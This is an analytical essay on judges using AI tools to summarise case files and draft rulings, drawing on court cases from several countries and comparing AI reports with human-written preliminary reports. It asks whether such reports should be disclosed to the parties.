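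Rodriguez gives the example of a request to decide an age discrimination case without a trial, where the evidence may include volumes of testimony. He would upload all the evidence and ask the software for any statements that appear discriminatory. It takes him only seconds to check each passage the software finds, but if it misses the only clear one, the employee may never get a trial. This search also covers only half of the dispute, so a judge would need a second search for the employer's explanations.

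### A tax judge's disclosure

An English tax decision from August 2025 is one of the few that explain how the judge used AI. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, McNall (2025) had to decide whether the UK tax authority, HMRC, should hand over more documents in eleven appeals worth about £15 million. McNall is a barrister and part-time judge, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. Both sides agreed that he could decide without a hearing.

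McNall used AI mainly to summarise the documents, apparently with the private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat that judges can use. He wrote in the decision that he treated the summaries only as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research. He said he chose this case because the issue was a narrow one of case management, the parties had set out their whole positions in writing, and he had heard no witnesses and did not have to assess anyone's honesty.

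McNall doesn't explain in the decision how he checked the summaries, and "accurate" doesn't mean "complete". But omissions were fairly easy to catch in this case. McNall lists the five written submissions he considered, few enough to read in full. Each party also knew its own arguments and could see from the decision whether he had missed one.

The dispute was about missing documents. The taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were not on HMRC's list, and they pointed to letters that HMRC's statement of its case allegedly did not mention. McNall considered several explanations, including that HMRC had not realised it had the letters, that it had thought them irrelevant, or that it had analysed its documents badly. Software can leave a letter out of a summary for similar reasons. The taxpayers could expose the gaps because they had their own copies. McNall ordered HMRC to search again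 and to disclose even documents that hurt its case.

A South African judge used AI on a more sensitive task in August 2026. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes, and the borrower said the bank had ignored his manual payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the borrower's records with the bank's ledger, "interrogated" the result and found that the bank had counted the payments. The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck, quoted in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026), sees value in such a use if the judge checks the output against the original records, including for omissions.

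A reconciliation is easier to check than a summary, because every payment should appear in both sets of records and the totals should match. But this one dealt with the borrower's main defence, whereas McNall's summaries covered written arguments. If the borrower first saw the reconciliation in the judgment, he could challenge it only by appealing. A court could avoid this by sending the reconciliation to both parties and giving them a few days to correct it.

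### First drafts in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is testing a tool called Learned Hand, which is separate from the assistant for debt cases. It can condense hundreds of pages of filings and draft a tentative ruling, the provisional decision that a California judge may issue before a hearing. It can also follow samples of the judge's own writing. About six civil judges received access in February 2026, and the contract costs just over $300,000, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

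The court defends the tool by comparing it with research attorneys and law clerks. Its spokesman said they have long summarised filings and helped with drafts, and that such help doesn't replace the judge's independent role. Judges in the programme must review and edit every draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. The company says its software runs a source check on each sentence of an order.

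Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that a draft can sway judges before they have done their own analysis. He agrees with the court that the software does what a clerk does, but this doesn't resolve his objection, because he thinks a clerk's draft also has too much influence if it arrives before the judge has taken a position. An anonymous judge outside the programme similarly said that even a draft the judge rejects becomes a "reference point".

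John Kralik, a retired judge of the same court, argues in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) that human assistants differ from software in important ways, because a judge can train a research attorney, learn how far to trust that person and have them reassigned if the work is poor. He threw away some research attorneys' work because he "didn't need a third bad brief" on top of the parties' two. He also worries that if a program misreads a precedent, the error could spread through an entire trial court.

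The point about shared errors is the stronger one. A judge can learn a program's habits too, and may find its draft easier to discard than a colleague's. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company, argues that software has an advantage over people because it can be tested for bias. But the company had not published test results when LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* appeared.

It is also unclear whether the tool has affected a live case. The court's chief executive told reporters that judges and their attorneys were using it to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A spokesperson said it had been tested only on motions the court had already decided, although the contract allows live ones. Testing on decided motions protects the parties and can reveal errors in the drafts. But it doesn't address Hochman's objection if the same judge wrote the original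 ruling, because that judge has already taken a position.

The parties may never find out that AI helped write a ruling. The Los Angeles policy requires disclosure only when AI has written the entire document. Judges in the programme must edit each draft, so no ruling that follows the rules would require disclosure.

The contract would also allow two uses in criminal cases: motions to exclude evidence and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. The court says it won't expand until it is satisfied with the results in civil cases. Court officials in neighbouring Riverside County, which has a smaller pilot, suggested that the company focus its criminal work on cases with "the largest paper records", such as challenges to death sentences. Software could save the most reading in those cases, but a judge would also find it hardest to notice an omission in them.

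### How two faulty orders got out

In 2025 two US federal judges issued orders that contained material invented by AI. Wu reports that the errors included citations of cases that don't exist, false descriptions of what a plaintiff had alleged and quotes the plaintiffs never said. Lawyers spotted the mistakes in both orders, and the judges corrected them. The Senate Judiciary Committee then asked for an explanation, and its chairman, Chuck Grassley, published the judges' letters that October.

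| | New Jersey | Mississippi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | Julien Neals | Henry Wingate |
| Dispute | Investors' class action | Challenge to state education policies |
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to draw together information from the court's record of the case |
| Review | The draft went out by mistake, without the usual review | An early draft went out without the usual review |
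| What changed | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting replaced a spoken one | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach copies of the cited cases |

By the judges' account, the errors got through because the usual checks never took place, not because someone read the drafts carefully and missed them. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how well judges review AI text, but better evidence about office procedure. A rule that requires human review does nothing if a draft can reach the public record without it, so a court needs a step that blocks publication until the judge has approved the final version.

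A written ban may not have prevented the faulty ruling in New Jersey. Judge Neals wrote that his chambers already prohibited such use of AI and that the intern had ignored the rule. A written rule is clearer, but a judge still has to notice when someone breaks it.

The Mississippi order is more relevant to case preparation because the clerk used AI on material from the case itself. Checking copies of the cited precedents would reveal an invented case, but not a statement falsely attributed to a plaintiff. The second clerk could catch such a statement by comparing the draft with the complaint and the sworn statements.

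When Wingate replaced the faulty order in July, he attributed the problem to clerical errors and did not mention AI. The parties did not learn that the clerk had used Perplexity until after the Senate asked.

### Should a faulty method undo a ruling?

In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because it could not tell how much of the judge's reasoning a chatbot had supplied. The judge had sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison, and the judgment still contained a line from the chatbot offering a revised section without citations, "ready to copy and paste". The appeal court ordered a new trial before a different judge, without needing to find that the man was innocent or that the evidence was weak.

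Courts in India disagreed over a similar question in early 2026. A junior judge in Vijayawada had rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report in a property dispute, citing four precedents that an AI tool had made up. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh let the order stand because it considered the legal principle correct even without the false citations. In February the Supreme Court of India said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not just an error, and temporarily stopped the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report.

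There is a good argument for the High Court's approach, since a new hearing takes time and money and may end in the same result. Courts also routinely uphold decisions containing mistakes that made no difference. But this approach works only if the higher court can separate the mistake from the reasoning. That is fairly easy with a false citation, which a court can strike out before asking whether other authority supports the ruling. In Chubut, the appeal judges didn't know which parts of the reasoning were the judge's own, so they had no sound version of it to rely on.

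An omission is closer to the Chubut case. If a judge rules against the bakery without learning of the email, an appeal court can't just add the email and leave the rest of the ruling in place, because the judge never decided whether the email counted as notice.

Losing parties have few other ways to hold a judge to account. In August 2026, a US federal court held that a judge was immune from a lawsuit over a ruling allegedly left entirely to AI, according to Tom's Hardware (*Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*). Appeals and disciplinary complaints are still possible, but both require someone to notice that something went wrong.

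### Errors that leave no trace

Known failures are a biased sample of all failures because some errors are easier to detect than others. By July 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified more than 1,700 cases involving AI hallucinations, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Most such cases involve lawyers or people who represent themselves. A fake precedent is easy to detect because anyone with a legal database can look it up and find nothing. An incomplete summary is harder to detect because someone needs both the summary and the file, and a reason to compare them.

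Suppose courts produce 10,000 AI summaries, of which 0.5% contain an invented citation and 10% leave out an important fact. If people notice 80% of the invented citations but only 1% of the omissions, the public record will contain 40 invented citations and 10 omissions. Anyone who relied on that record would think invented citations were four times as common as omissions, when omissions were in fact 20 times as common. These rates are made up, but the distortion appears whenever one kind of error is much easier to notice than another.

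Judges often depend on the opposing side to expose even invented citations. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, wrote that they were unlikely to find fake cases in lawyers' filings unless the other side pointed them out. But the opposing side may cite fake cases too. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cancelled a civil trial and punished four lawyers after both sides had done so.

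Another judge in the survey had heard of an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. A reader who had been in court would be puzzled by the unfamiliar name. If the software had left out a real witness instead, the summary would have contained no unfamiliar name to check.

Slant is even harder to detect. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gives an example in *Reimagining justice*, by Butler (2026). Large law firms, which tend to defend employers, publish more articles than lawyers for employees do, so if a judge asks the software for the legal framework in a discrimination case, it may draw more on the defence side. The answer can lean towards the employer even if every source is real and every sentence is correct. Braswell therefore also asks the software for contrary views.

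The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, an account of a webinar on the interviews with early adopters, also says that invented cases are relatively easy to detect and that bias is the subtler problem. It warns that strict disclosure rules could push judges towards "shadow use", relying on AI without admitting it. Braswell opposes mandatory disclosure because it could discourage judges from learning about the technology. That is a real drawback, but without disclosure the parties have no reason to look for an omission, and researchers can't compare cases where judges used AI with cases where they didn't.

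The record of good practice is selective too. McNall chose to disclose his use of AI in a case that suited it, and the judges who gave interviews were enthusiasts who could describe their own precautions. In the Chubut case, by contrast, one leftover sentence in the judgment revealed the use of AI. If the judge had deleted it, the appeal court might not have suspected that a chatbot had written any of the reasoning.

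## How courts treat preliminary reports written by people

Judges relied on reports and drafts written by other people long before they had AI, so courts have already had to decide whether the parties may see such documents. Some courts treat a preliminary report as a private working paper, while others send it to the parties and let them respond.

### France's reporting judges

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with preliminary reports mainly in cases against France. It derives the adversarial principle and equality of arms from the guarantee of a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Equality of arms means that neither party may be at a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent.

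In *Case of Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd v. France* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights examined a criminal appeal to the Cour de cassation. The reporting judge had written a draft judgment and a two-part report. The first part described the facts, the procedure and the grounds of appeal, and the second analysed the law and gave an opinion on the outcome. The advocate-general, who advises the judges, received both documents well before the hearing, but the two appellants and their lawyers received neither.

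The court found the appeal procedure unfair, by 19 votes to two, because the advocate-general had the draft and the second part of the report and could use them to argue for or against the appellants. The advocate-general was not one of the judges hearing the appeal. The court did not hold that the appellants should have seen the draft. It described the draft and the second part of the report as "legitimately privileged from disclosure" because they belonged to the judges' deliberations.

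France could therefore fix the problem by showing the advocate-general less, and the Cour de cassation later did roughly that. It now gives the descriptive report to both the parties and the advocate-general, and only the bench sees the reporting judge's opinion and draft. The Assemblée nationale's *Ouverture avancée des données judiciaires* ("Advanced opening of judicial data") analyses a French bill on open court data, which accordingly refers to reporting judges' "public reports".

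One of the dissenters, Judge De Meyer, asked what harm the old practice had done, since the reporting judge and the advocate-general were independent and impartial. Nobody had shown otherwise. But even an impartial person can misread a file, and a party who never sees the report can't point out the mistake.

### An opinion in public and a draft in private

Three years later, the court considered France's administrative courts in *Kress v. France* (2001). A woman had sued a hospital, and her case reached the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. There, an independent judge, misleadingly called the Government Commissioner, studies the file after the reporting judge. The Commissioner then recommends an outcome at the public hearing, after the lawyers have spoken.

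Mrs Kress complained that she could neither read this opinion before the hearing nor reply to it there. The court rejected the complaint. Neither her opponent nor the judges had seen the opinion in advance, so equality of arms was intact. Her lawyer could ask the Commissioner beforehand for the general direction of the opinion and could answer it afterwards in a written memorandum, an option the court called "vital". If the Commissioner raised a new legal ground, the presiding judge would adjourn so that the parties could address it.

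The court did find a breach in the Commissioner's then attending the judges' private deliberations, even without a vote. France said this was useful because the Commissioner had studied the file most recently and could answer questions about it. The court held that this "purely technical assistance" mattered less than a guarantee that the Commissioner could not influence the outcome in private.

The clearest ruling on drafts is the European Court of Human Rights' *Marc-Antoine c. France* (2013). François Marc-Antoine, an administrative judge, had challenged a decision to promote others instead of him. He complained that the reporting judge's draft decision had been given to the "public rapporteur", as the Government Commissioner was by then called, but not to him. The court unanimously rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. The draft was a confidential working document from within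 the bench, so the adversarial principle did not apply to it.

The court also thought that passing the draft to the public rapporteur helped the parties. The rapporteur uses it to prepare an opinion, from which the parties can learn how the court is reading the file and reply before the judges decide. Marc-Antoine argued that giving the parties the draft would be simpler. He also claimed that the judges generally did not read the memoranda that parties sent in reply. Two lawyers' organisations, whose members represent the people whom secrecy might harm, supported the existing system.

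*Reinhardt* and *Marc-Antoine* both concerned a draft that the parties never saw, but had opposite results. The main difference is that the draft went to an advocate-general outside the court in *Reinhardt* and to a public rapporteur who was a member of the court in *Marc-Antoine*. The rulings therefore depend more on who else had the draft than on how strongly it influenced the judges.

This leaves room for omissions. In *Marc-Antoine*, the court repeated its earlier view that a reporting judge's report at the Conseil d'État only summarizes papers the parties already have, so reading it gives nobody an advantage over them. That answers a complaint about unequal information, but not the bakery's problem, which is that the judge may read the summary instead of the papers. The risk is real on a large bench. According to the *Kress* judgment, when 12 or 17 judges of the Conseil d'État sit together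 on the most important cases, only the president and the reporting judge already know the case.

### The EU courts' report for the hearing

The EU's courts used to give the parties a summary of each side's arguments before a hearing. At the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the reporting judge prepared this "report for the hearing", and lawyers could use it to check whether the judge had understood them. The judge also wrote a preliminary report for colleagues, which the parties did not receive.

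The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Court of Justice* (2011) proposed to drop the report for the hearing, a summary that the parties could correct. The explanatory notes gave two reasons: writing and translating these reports took up a significant share of the court's resources, and the reports contributed little because they merely repeated the parties' arguments. The preliminary report remained "strictly for the Court's internal use", so the parties couldn't see it.

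The saving was probably large in a court that works in many languages, and repeating arguments may add little for judges who have read them. But the second reason assumes that the summary is faithful, and the parties can check this only if they receive the summary.

The General Court of the European Union, which sits below the Court of Justice, has moved in the same direction more slowly. Its *Amendments to the Practice Rules* (2025) describes the summary report as "grouping together or reformulating" the parties' arguments, which involves more judgment than repeating them. Since 1 June 2025, the reporting judge has written one only when the judge or the court considers it appropriate. The court again cited translation costs, as well as delay. Its *Aide-mémoire* (2025), a guide for the parties' lawyers, says the court tries to send them any such report three weeks before the hearing.

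The EFTA Court, which rules on European market law for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, has shortened its report for the hearing in cases where a national court asks it for advice. According to the court's *Consultation future of the report for the hearing* (2024), the report now lists the answer each participant proposes but not the arguments. The court publishes the full written arguments shortly after the judgment, when scholars can study them but it is too late for a participant to correct a misunderstanding.

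A critic in Rett24's *The EFTA Court evades democratic control* objected that the court had shortened the report without public notice or outside consultation. The critic also rejected the comparison with the Court of Justice, which has a heavier caseload and, in important cases, an Advocate General who publicly discusses the arguments in detail. The EFTA Court has no Advocate General. The objection is fair, since a court that relies on other safeguards to justify dropping a summary needs to have them.

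### Objecting to a magistrate judge's report

American federal courts give the parties a full draft of the reasoning and a deadline for attacking it. A district judge may refer a motion that could end the case to a magistrate judge, who can recommend an outcome but not order it unless the parties consent. The procedure comes from section 636(b)(1) of title 28 of the United States Code and from Rule 72 of the civil procedure rules:

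1. The magistrate judge considers the parties' arguments and writes a report and recommendation, with proposed findings of fact and a proposed outcome.
2. The parties have 14 days to file specific written objections.
3. The district judge reviews the challenged parts *de novo*, which means deciding them afresh without deferring to the report.
4. The district judge accepts, rejects or changes the recommendation, or sends the matter back. The judge may also take more evidence.

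A judge can review a magistrate's findings afresh without holding a new hearing. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a district judge to decide on the record the magistrate had compiled, without hearing the witnesses again.

The October 2025 appeal decision in *Nambiar v. The Central Orthopedic Group* shows how much depends on the objections to a report. A doctor claimed that a medical practice had dismissed her because of her age and sex, while the practice blamed complaints from patients and staff. A magistrate judge recommended ruling for the practice without a trial. The doctor objected that the report relied on inadmissible evidence and ignored evidence that the complaints were a pretext. The district judge treated these objections as mere repetition, checked the report only for clear error and adopted it in full.

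In *Nambiar v. The Central Orthopedic Group, LLP*, Merriam (2025), writing for the appeal court, held that this was a mistake. An objection must identify a specific fault, but it may repeat an argument the magistrate judge rejected. A party generally can't raise a new argument after the report, so a ban on old ones would leave it almost nothing to argue. Merriam traced the need for fresh review to the Constitution, which reserves federal judicial power for judges with life tenure, whereas magistrate judges serve fixed terms.

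The doctor still lost. The appeal court reviewed her sex discrimination claim itself and found that the practice was entitled to win. Her age discrimination claim had already failed. The report included a warning that she had to object within 14 days to keep her right to appeal, but she mentioned age only once, in passing, in her objections, so she forfeited the claim.

When nobody objects to the report, the district judge looks only for clear error. One ruling on FindLaw defines this as a "definite and firm conviction" of a mistake after reviewing the entire record. The official note to Rule 72 sets a less demanding standard, under which the judge need only find no clear error "on the face of the record". In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to refuse appeals from parties who had not objected. The rule applies whether people fail to object by choice or by accident.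 In *Itwaru v. The New York*, on the legal database Midpage, a plaintiff obtained 30 extra days to object in August 2025 but withdrew the request later that day and filed nothing.

If the oven report were a magistrate judge's recommendation, the bakery's lawyer could object that it left out the email, and the district judge would have to decide the question of notice anew. If the lawyer missed the deadline to object, probably nobody else would find the email.

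### How often judges adopt the reports

Magistrate judges wrote 56,382 of these reports, presumably in a single year, according to the Federal Bar Association (2014). The total covers prisoners' petitions, Social Security cases and other referred matters. Data on what happens to the reports are much less complete.

IP/DE's *Another Bite at the Apple* (2022), a blog post about patent litigation in Delaware, counted 56 decisions on objections in 2021. Judges upheld the objections in eight, or 14.3%. A smaller count on the legal news site JD Supra covered 14 reports in one federal court's 2019 cases. Parties objected to ten. One objection was still pending, and in the other nine cases the district judge rejected the objections and adopted the report in full.

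These two counts are consistent, because with only nine decisions, a true success rate as high as 28% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Both samples are far from typical, since most of the reports in the national total concern prisoners and benefit claimants, many of whom have no lawyer. Patent litigants usually have expensive lawyers, so if they seldom succeed, other parties may do worse.

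A high adoption rate can mean that the reports are good or that the district judges defer to them. Losing parties often object even when their case is weak, so most objections ought to fail. A federal appeals court saw no reason to "infer abdication from adoption" in a 1989 case quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona. This is sensible, because a judge who carefully studies an accurate report will also adopt it. But it means that adoption is almost useless as evidence of control, and a party who suspects that the judge didn't review the report has little other evidence.

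*The Shadow Judiciary* examines ten years of summary judgment motions, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, in northern Georgia. It found that a magistrate judge's involvement affected the outcome, especially in complex cases and those where the plaintiff had no lawyer. This gives some reason to suspect that district judges defer to magistrate judges' reports, since the effect should be small if their review removed all of the report's influence. But courts don't assign magistrate judges at random, and some magistrate judges decided the motion themselves with the parties' consent, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from deference.

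Fresh review also takes time. IP/DE quotes Colm Connolly, then Delaware's chief federal judge, who said that referring a motion often fails to save time because it "inevitably results in objections". The district judge then has to redo part of the work. That extra work is a sign that the procedure has some effect, and a court that wants the protection probably has to give up some of the time savings.

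### An hour to answer in California

Tentative rulings don't bind a California judge, who can change them after hearing the lawyers. Lawyers can see from a tentative ruling which points are likely to matter and use their time at the hearing to attack its reasoning. In Los Angeles, the Learned Hand tool drafts tentative rulings.

Under one version of the procedure in rule 3.1308 of the California Rules of Court, the court must publish its tentative ruling by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing. A party who wants to argue must tell the court and the other side by 4 p.m. that day. If nobody does and the court hasn't asked for argument, the tentative ruling becomes the ruling. A lawyer may have only an hour to notice that an email is missing from the tentative ruling.

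A one-hour deadline for giving notice is much harder on someone without a lawyer, who may not know that the ruling is online, than on a lawyer who has just prepared the motion and knows the file. Courts can also use a more lenient version of the rule that lets the parties argue without giving notice.

### Taiwan's technical examination officers

Courts that decide patent cases need help with engineering and chemistry as well as with the case file. Taiwan's specialist intellectual property court employs technical examination officers, many of whom come from the patent office. They study the technical issues, question the parties and witnesses, and write reports for the judge. In the terms used for AI, much of their work consists of technical flags.

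For years, the court's procedural rules kept these reports secret. Lawyers complained that an officer could effectively decide a patent case in a document that neither side could read. The judge had to let the parties debate any specialist knowledge before relying on it, but people outside the court could not easily tell where that knowledge had come from.

An amended law on intellectual property cases, in force since 30 August 2023, changed this in part. Article 6 allows the court to disclose all or part of an officer's report when it considers this necessary. It also expressly requires the judge to let the parties argue about specialist knowledge from the officer before basing a decision on it. If the officer tells the judge that an older patent already describes the same hinge, the parties must be able to argue about that patent, but the court still does not have to disclose the report.

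This is a reasonable compromise when a report states something incorrectly, because officers can write frankly and the parties can answer any technical point that counts against them. It works less well when a report leaves something out. If the officer overlooks the older patent, the report contains no specialist knowledge about it for the judge to disclose, and only a party who sees the whole report can notice that the patent is missing.

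The main procedures differ as follows.

| Document | Do the parties see it before the decision? | How can they answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French reporting judge's draft | No | Only indirectly, through other documents or the hearing |
| French public rapporteur's opinion | The outline before the hearing, the rest at it | Written memorandum |
| Court of Justice's preliminary report | No | They can't |
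| General Court's summary report | Yes, if the judge writes one | At the hearing, usually three weeks later |
| US magistrate judge's report | Yes | Specific objections within 14 days |
| California tentative ruling | Yes, often the afternoon before | At the hearing, sometimes only after giving notice |
| Taiwanese technical report | Only if the court discloses it | Argument on specialist knowledge the judge will rely on |

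### When the judge copies a party's draft

Judges sometimes take their reasons from a document that one of the parties wrote. This makes it especially hard to say whether the decision is still the judge's own, because the party wrote the document to win.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered a trial judge's use of a draft written by the winning side. Phyllis Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme, had sued for sex discrimination. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won, then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from the draft.

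The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winning side's draft findings word for word, especially when the draft makes assertions without citing the evidence. But it held that even copied findings count as the court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In Anderson's case, it saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's own considered conclusions, because the judge had decided before asking for the draft and the losing side had been able to respond to it.

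American appeal courts are stricter about copied opinions than about copied findings about what happened, because an opinion is supposed to show the parties how the judge reasoned. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeal court reversed a ruling because the judge had adopted one side's proposed opinion almost word for word.

The leading Canadian case, *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), involved far more copying than *Anderson*. A child had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge found several defendants liable. The judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's written arguments, without acknowledgement. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying.

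The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It presumes that judges act with integrity and impartiality. To rebut that presumption, the party challenging the judgment must show that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues, evidence and law with an independent mind. Copying counts as evidence of this, but it isn't enough by itself. Here, the judge had written 47 paragraphs mainly in his own words and had rejected some of the family's claims, which suggested that he had thought about the case. The court then reviewed the findings on their merits and upheld liability against only one doctor.

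The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013), where about 94% of the words in a judgment came from the winning lawyer's closing submissions. The court strongly disapproved of the practice but let the judgment stand because the trial judge had dealt with the losing side's main arguments. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, remarked that computers had made such copying very easy to do and to prove.

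Practical reasons support this tolerance. Judges routinely borrow accurate summaries of facts and law, and a rule against copying might lead them to reword good text without thinking any harder. A retrial would also punish a family that had done nothing wrong. The test's weakness is that a few visible changes can count heavily towards passing it. A judge who corrected two dates in the oven draft and reduced a costs order would leave signs of independent thought without having seen the email.

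The losing side in the copying cases also had a safeguard, because it could compare the judgment with its source line by line and show the appeal court what the judge had taken and changed. A party who loses on the basis of a reporting judge's confidential draft can't make that comparison.

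## Whether an AI report can be a neutral base for argument

If the parties could read the oven report before the hearing, both lawyers would probably build their arguments around it. The bakery's lawyer would attack the line about missing notice, and the supplier's lawyer would defend it. A court might welcome this, since a common text can keep both sides addressing the same points. But the supplier gains an advantage unless the report is neutral, and people use "neutral" in at least three senses.

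### No stake, equal treatment, no effect

Neutrality is easiest to achieve in the sense of having no stake in the outcome. Software gains nothing if the supplier wins. A ministry may want shorter backlogs and a developer may want its contract renewed, but neither has much reason to favor oven suppliers over bakeries.

Equal treatment of both sides is harder. The oven software ran the same search over everyone's documents, but it searched for the words of clause 14, so it favoured whoever wrote in legal language.

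Errors that affect both sides equally often can still favor one of them. A claimant usually has to prove every contested part of a claim, while the defendant needs to defeat only one. Suppose a claim rests on four documents, and the software has a 10% chance of omitting each important document, whichever side it helps. The chance that the report includes all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so in about a third of such cases it omits something that could defeat the claim. A defendant who relies on a single document faces only a 10% risk. These figures are invented and treat omissions as independent, but the imbalance comes from the burden of proof, so removing bias from the software would not fix it.

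In the most demanding sense, a neutral report has no effect on the result. Taken literally, this would make the report useless because, as Green argued about risk scores, a tool that changes no decisions can't improve any. A more sensible standard is that a judge with the report should decide as the same judge would after carefully reading the whole file. The oven report fails this test if the email would have changed the judge's mind.

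A report with no omissions could fail it too. Here are two ways to present the same facts:

| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undisputed | The bakery sent no message that mentions clause 14 | The bakery complained to the supplier in writing on 4 March |
| First issue | Does the lack of a formal notice bar the claim? | Does clause 14 require more than a written complaint? |

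Both versions are accurate, but most readers would expect the supplier to win after reading the first and the bakery after reading the second. The "undisputed" row probably has the most influence, because nobody spends time at a hearing on a point that everyone supposedly accepts. The order of the issues also matters, because if clause 14 comes first, a judge who thinks the claim fails there never reaches the lost sales.

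People who write reports make the same choices, and without any report the judge would start from the claimant's account. But readers know that account is partisan and discount it, whereas they are less likely to discount a document that comes from the court. A court would therefore do better to call the report a draft for correction than to call it neutral.

### Why the parties should see it

The bakery's owner wrote the email and would notice within minutes that the report leaves it out. The supplier's lawyer would look just as hard for omissions that hurt the supplier. The parties should therefore catch most omissions that hurt either one. They are less likely to mention a fact that both would rather leave out, such as a safety defect that affects other buyers of the same oven.

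The adversarial principle also favours disclosure, since the report could influence the court. The European Court of Human Rights lets judges keep their own drafts private, so the case for disclosure depends largely on whether a machine-written report is more like a judge's draft or an outside opinion. It is like a draft because the judge orders it and can ignore it, as with a clerk's memo. But nobody on the bench wrote it, and an outside company usually designed the software. The report seems more like an outside opinion when the judge learns the facts from it than when the judge has already read the file.

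Without disclosure, a party who suspects that AI shaped a decision has to guess. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the loser of a private arbitration asked a federal court in California to cancel the result, arguing that the arbitrator had handed the job to AI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), he pointed to untrue statements that were not in the record, and to ChatGPT's opinion that AI had probably written the award. His claim failed on procedural grounds. ChatGPT's opinion is poor evidence of who wrote a text, but he had little else to go on. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could recognise too much reliance on AI in a decision that contains no obvious inventions.

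A Quebec court annulled an award in 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist and that AI had apparently made up, according to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*. The court asked whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties had agreed on, and it did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Like the dispute over the oven, this one involved a notice clause, with a 90-day limit. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court upheld the clause and held that an arbitrator's error of law was no ground for annulment. If the software had left out a letter instead of inventing authorities, the award would probably have survived, because the losing side would have had nothing to show the court.

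### Lemaire's proposal

Anne-Sophie Lemaire calls for more than disclosure in *La transformation digitale de la justice* ("The digital transformation of justice"), a 2026 doctoral thesis for the universities of Namur and Liège in Belgium. It covers civil cases and mainly "predictive" tools, which forecast how a case will end. Lemaire argues that once such a forecast exists, nobody can proceed as if it didn't. If the judge never mentions it, the parties may feel they took part in a sham whose result was fixed in advance.

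Lemaire therefore proposes that judges give fuller reasons and bring the "algorithmic element" into the debate between the parties, with the judge taking an active part. The parties would learn how the judge views the forecast before the judgment, while they can still adapt their arguments or use the information in settlement talks. Lemaire also expects cases to proceed in several rounds, each narrowing the disputed facts and legal points, so that less depends on one final hearing. The model is software development, in which teams build a product in short cycles and improve it each time.

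In the oven case, the judge might write to both sides: "The software found no written notice, and I am inclined to treat that as decisive. Does either of you disagree?" The bakery's lawyer would reply by citing page 212. Asking this is better than only sending out the report, because the lawyer learns which of the report's 40 items could decide the case. Asking could help even more if the owner had no lawyer, since the judge could ask in plain words whether the bakery had complained in writing that week.

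The proposal fits forecasts better than summaries. A judge can openly accept or reject a forecast because it is a single statement, but a summary contains hundreds of small choices, and the judge can take a position only on the ones they are aware of. If the flag about notice were missing from the report too, the judge would have no reason to ask about a complaint. The parties therefore need the whole document for summaries, as well as the judge's view of it.

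### Why disclosure could backfire

Judges deliberate in private so that they can try out ideas and drop them. If the parties could read every question a judge put to the software, the judge might ask fewer. This is a good reason to keep a judge's chats private, but it doesn't apply to a standard report that the software writes with the same instructions in every case, before the judge has looked at the file. Such a report reveals nothing about the judge's thinking. A court could disclose the report and the standard instructions, and keep the judge's later questions confidential.

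Disclosure can also make the judge appear to have prejudged the case. An owner who reads "claim may fail" on the court's letterhead may conclude that the case is lost and accept a poor settlement. Lemaire sees negotiation as one use of a forecast but doubts that talks between parties with unequal means lead to fair results. Lemaire also rejects the rule in some legal systems that claimants who refuse an offer and then win less in court must pay all the costs. If a report only prepares the case, the court can reduce the appearance of prejudgment by leaving out any view of the outcome. It could replace "claim may fail" with "the software found no notice; please identify any document that could count as one".

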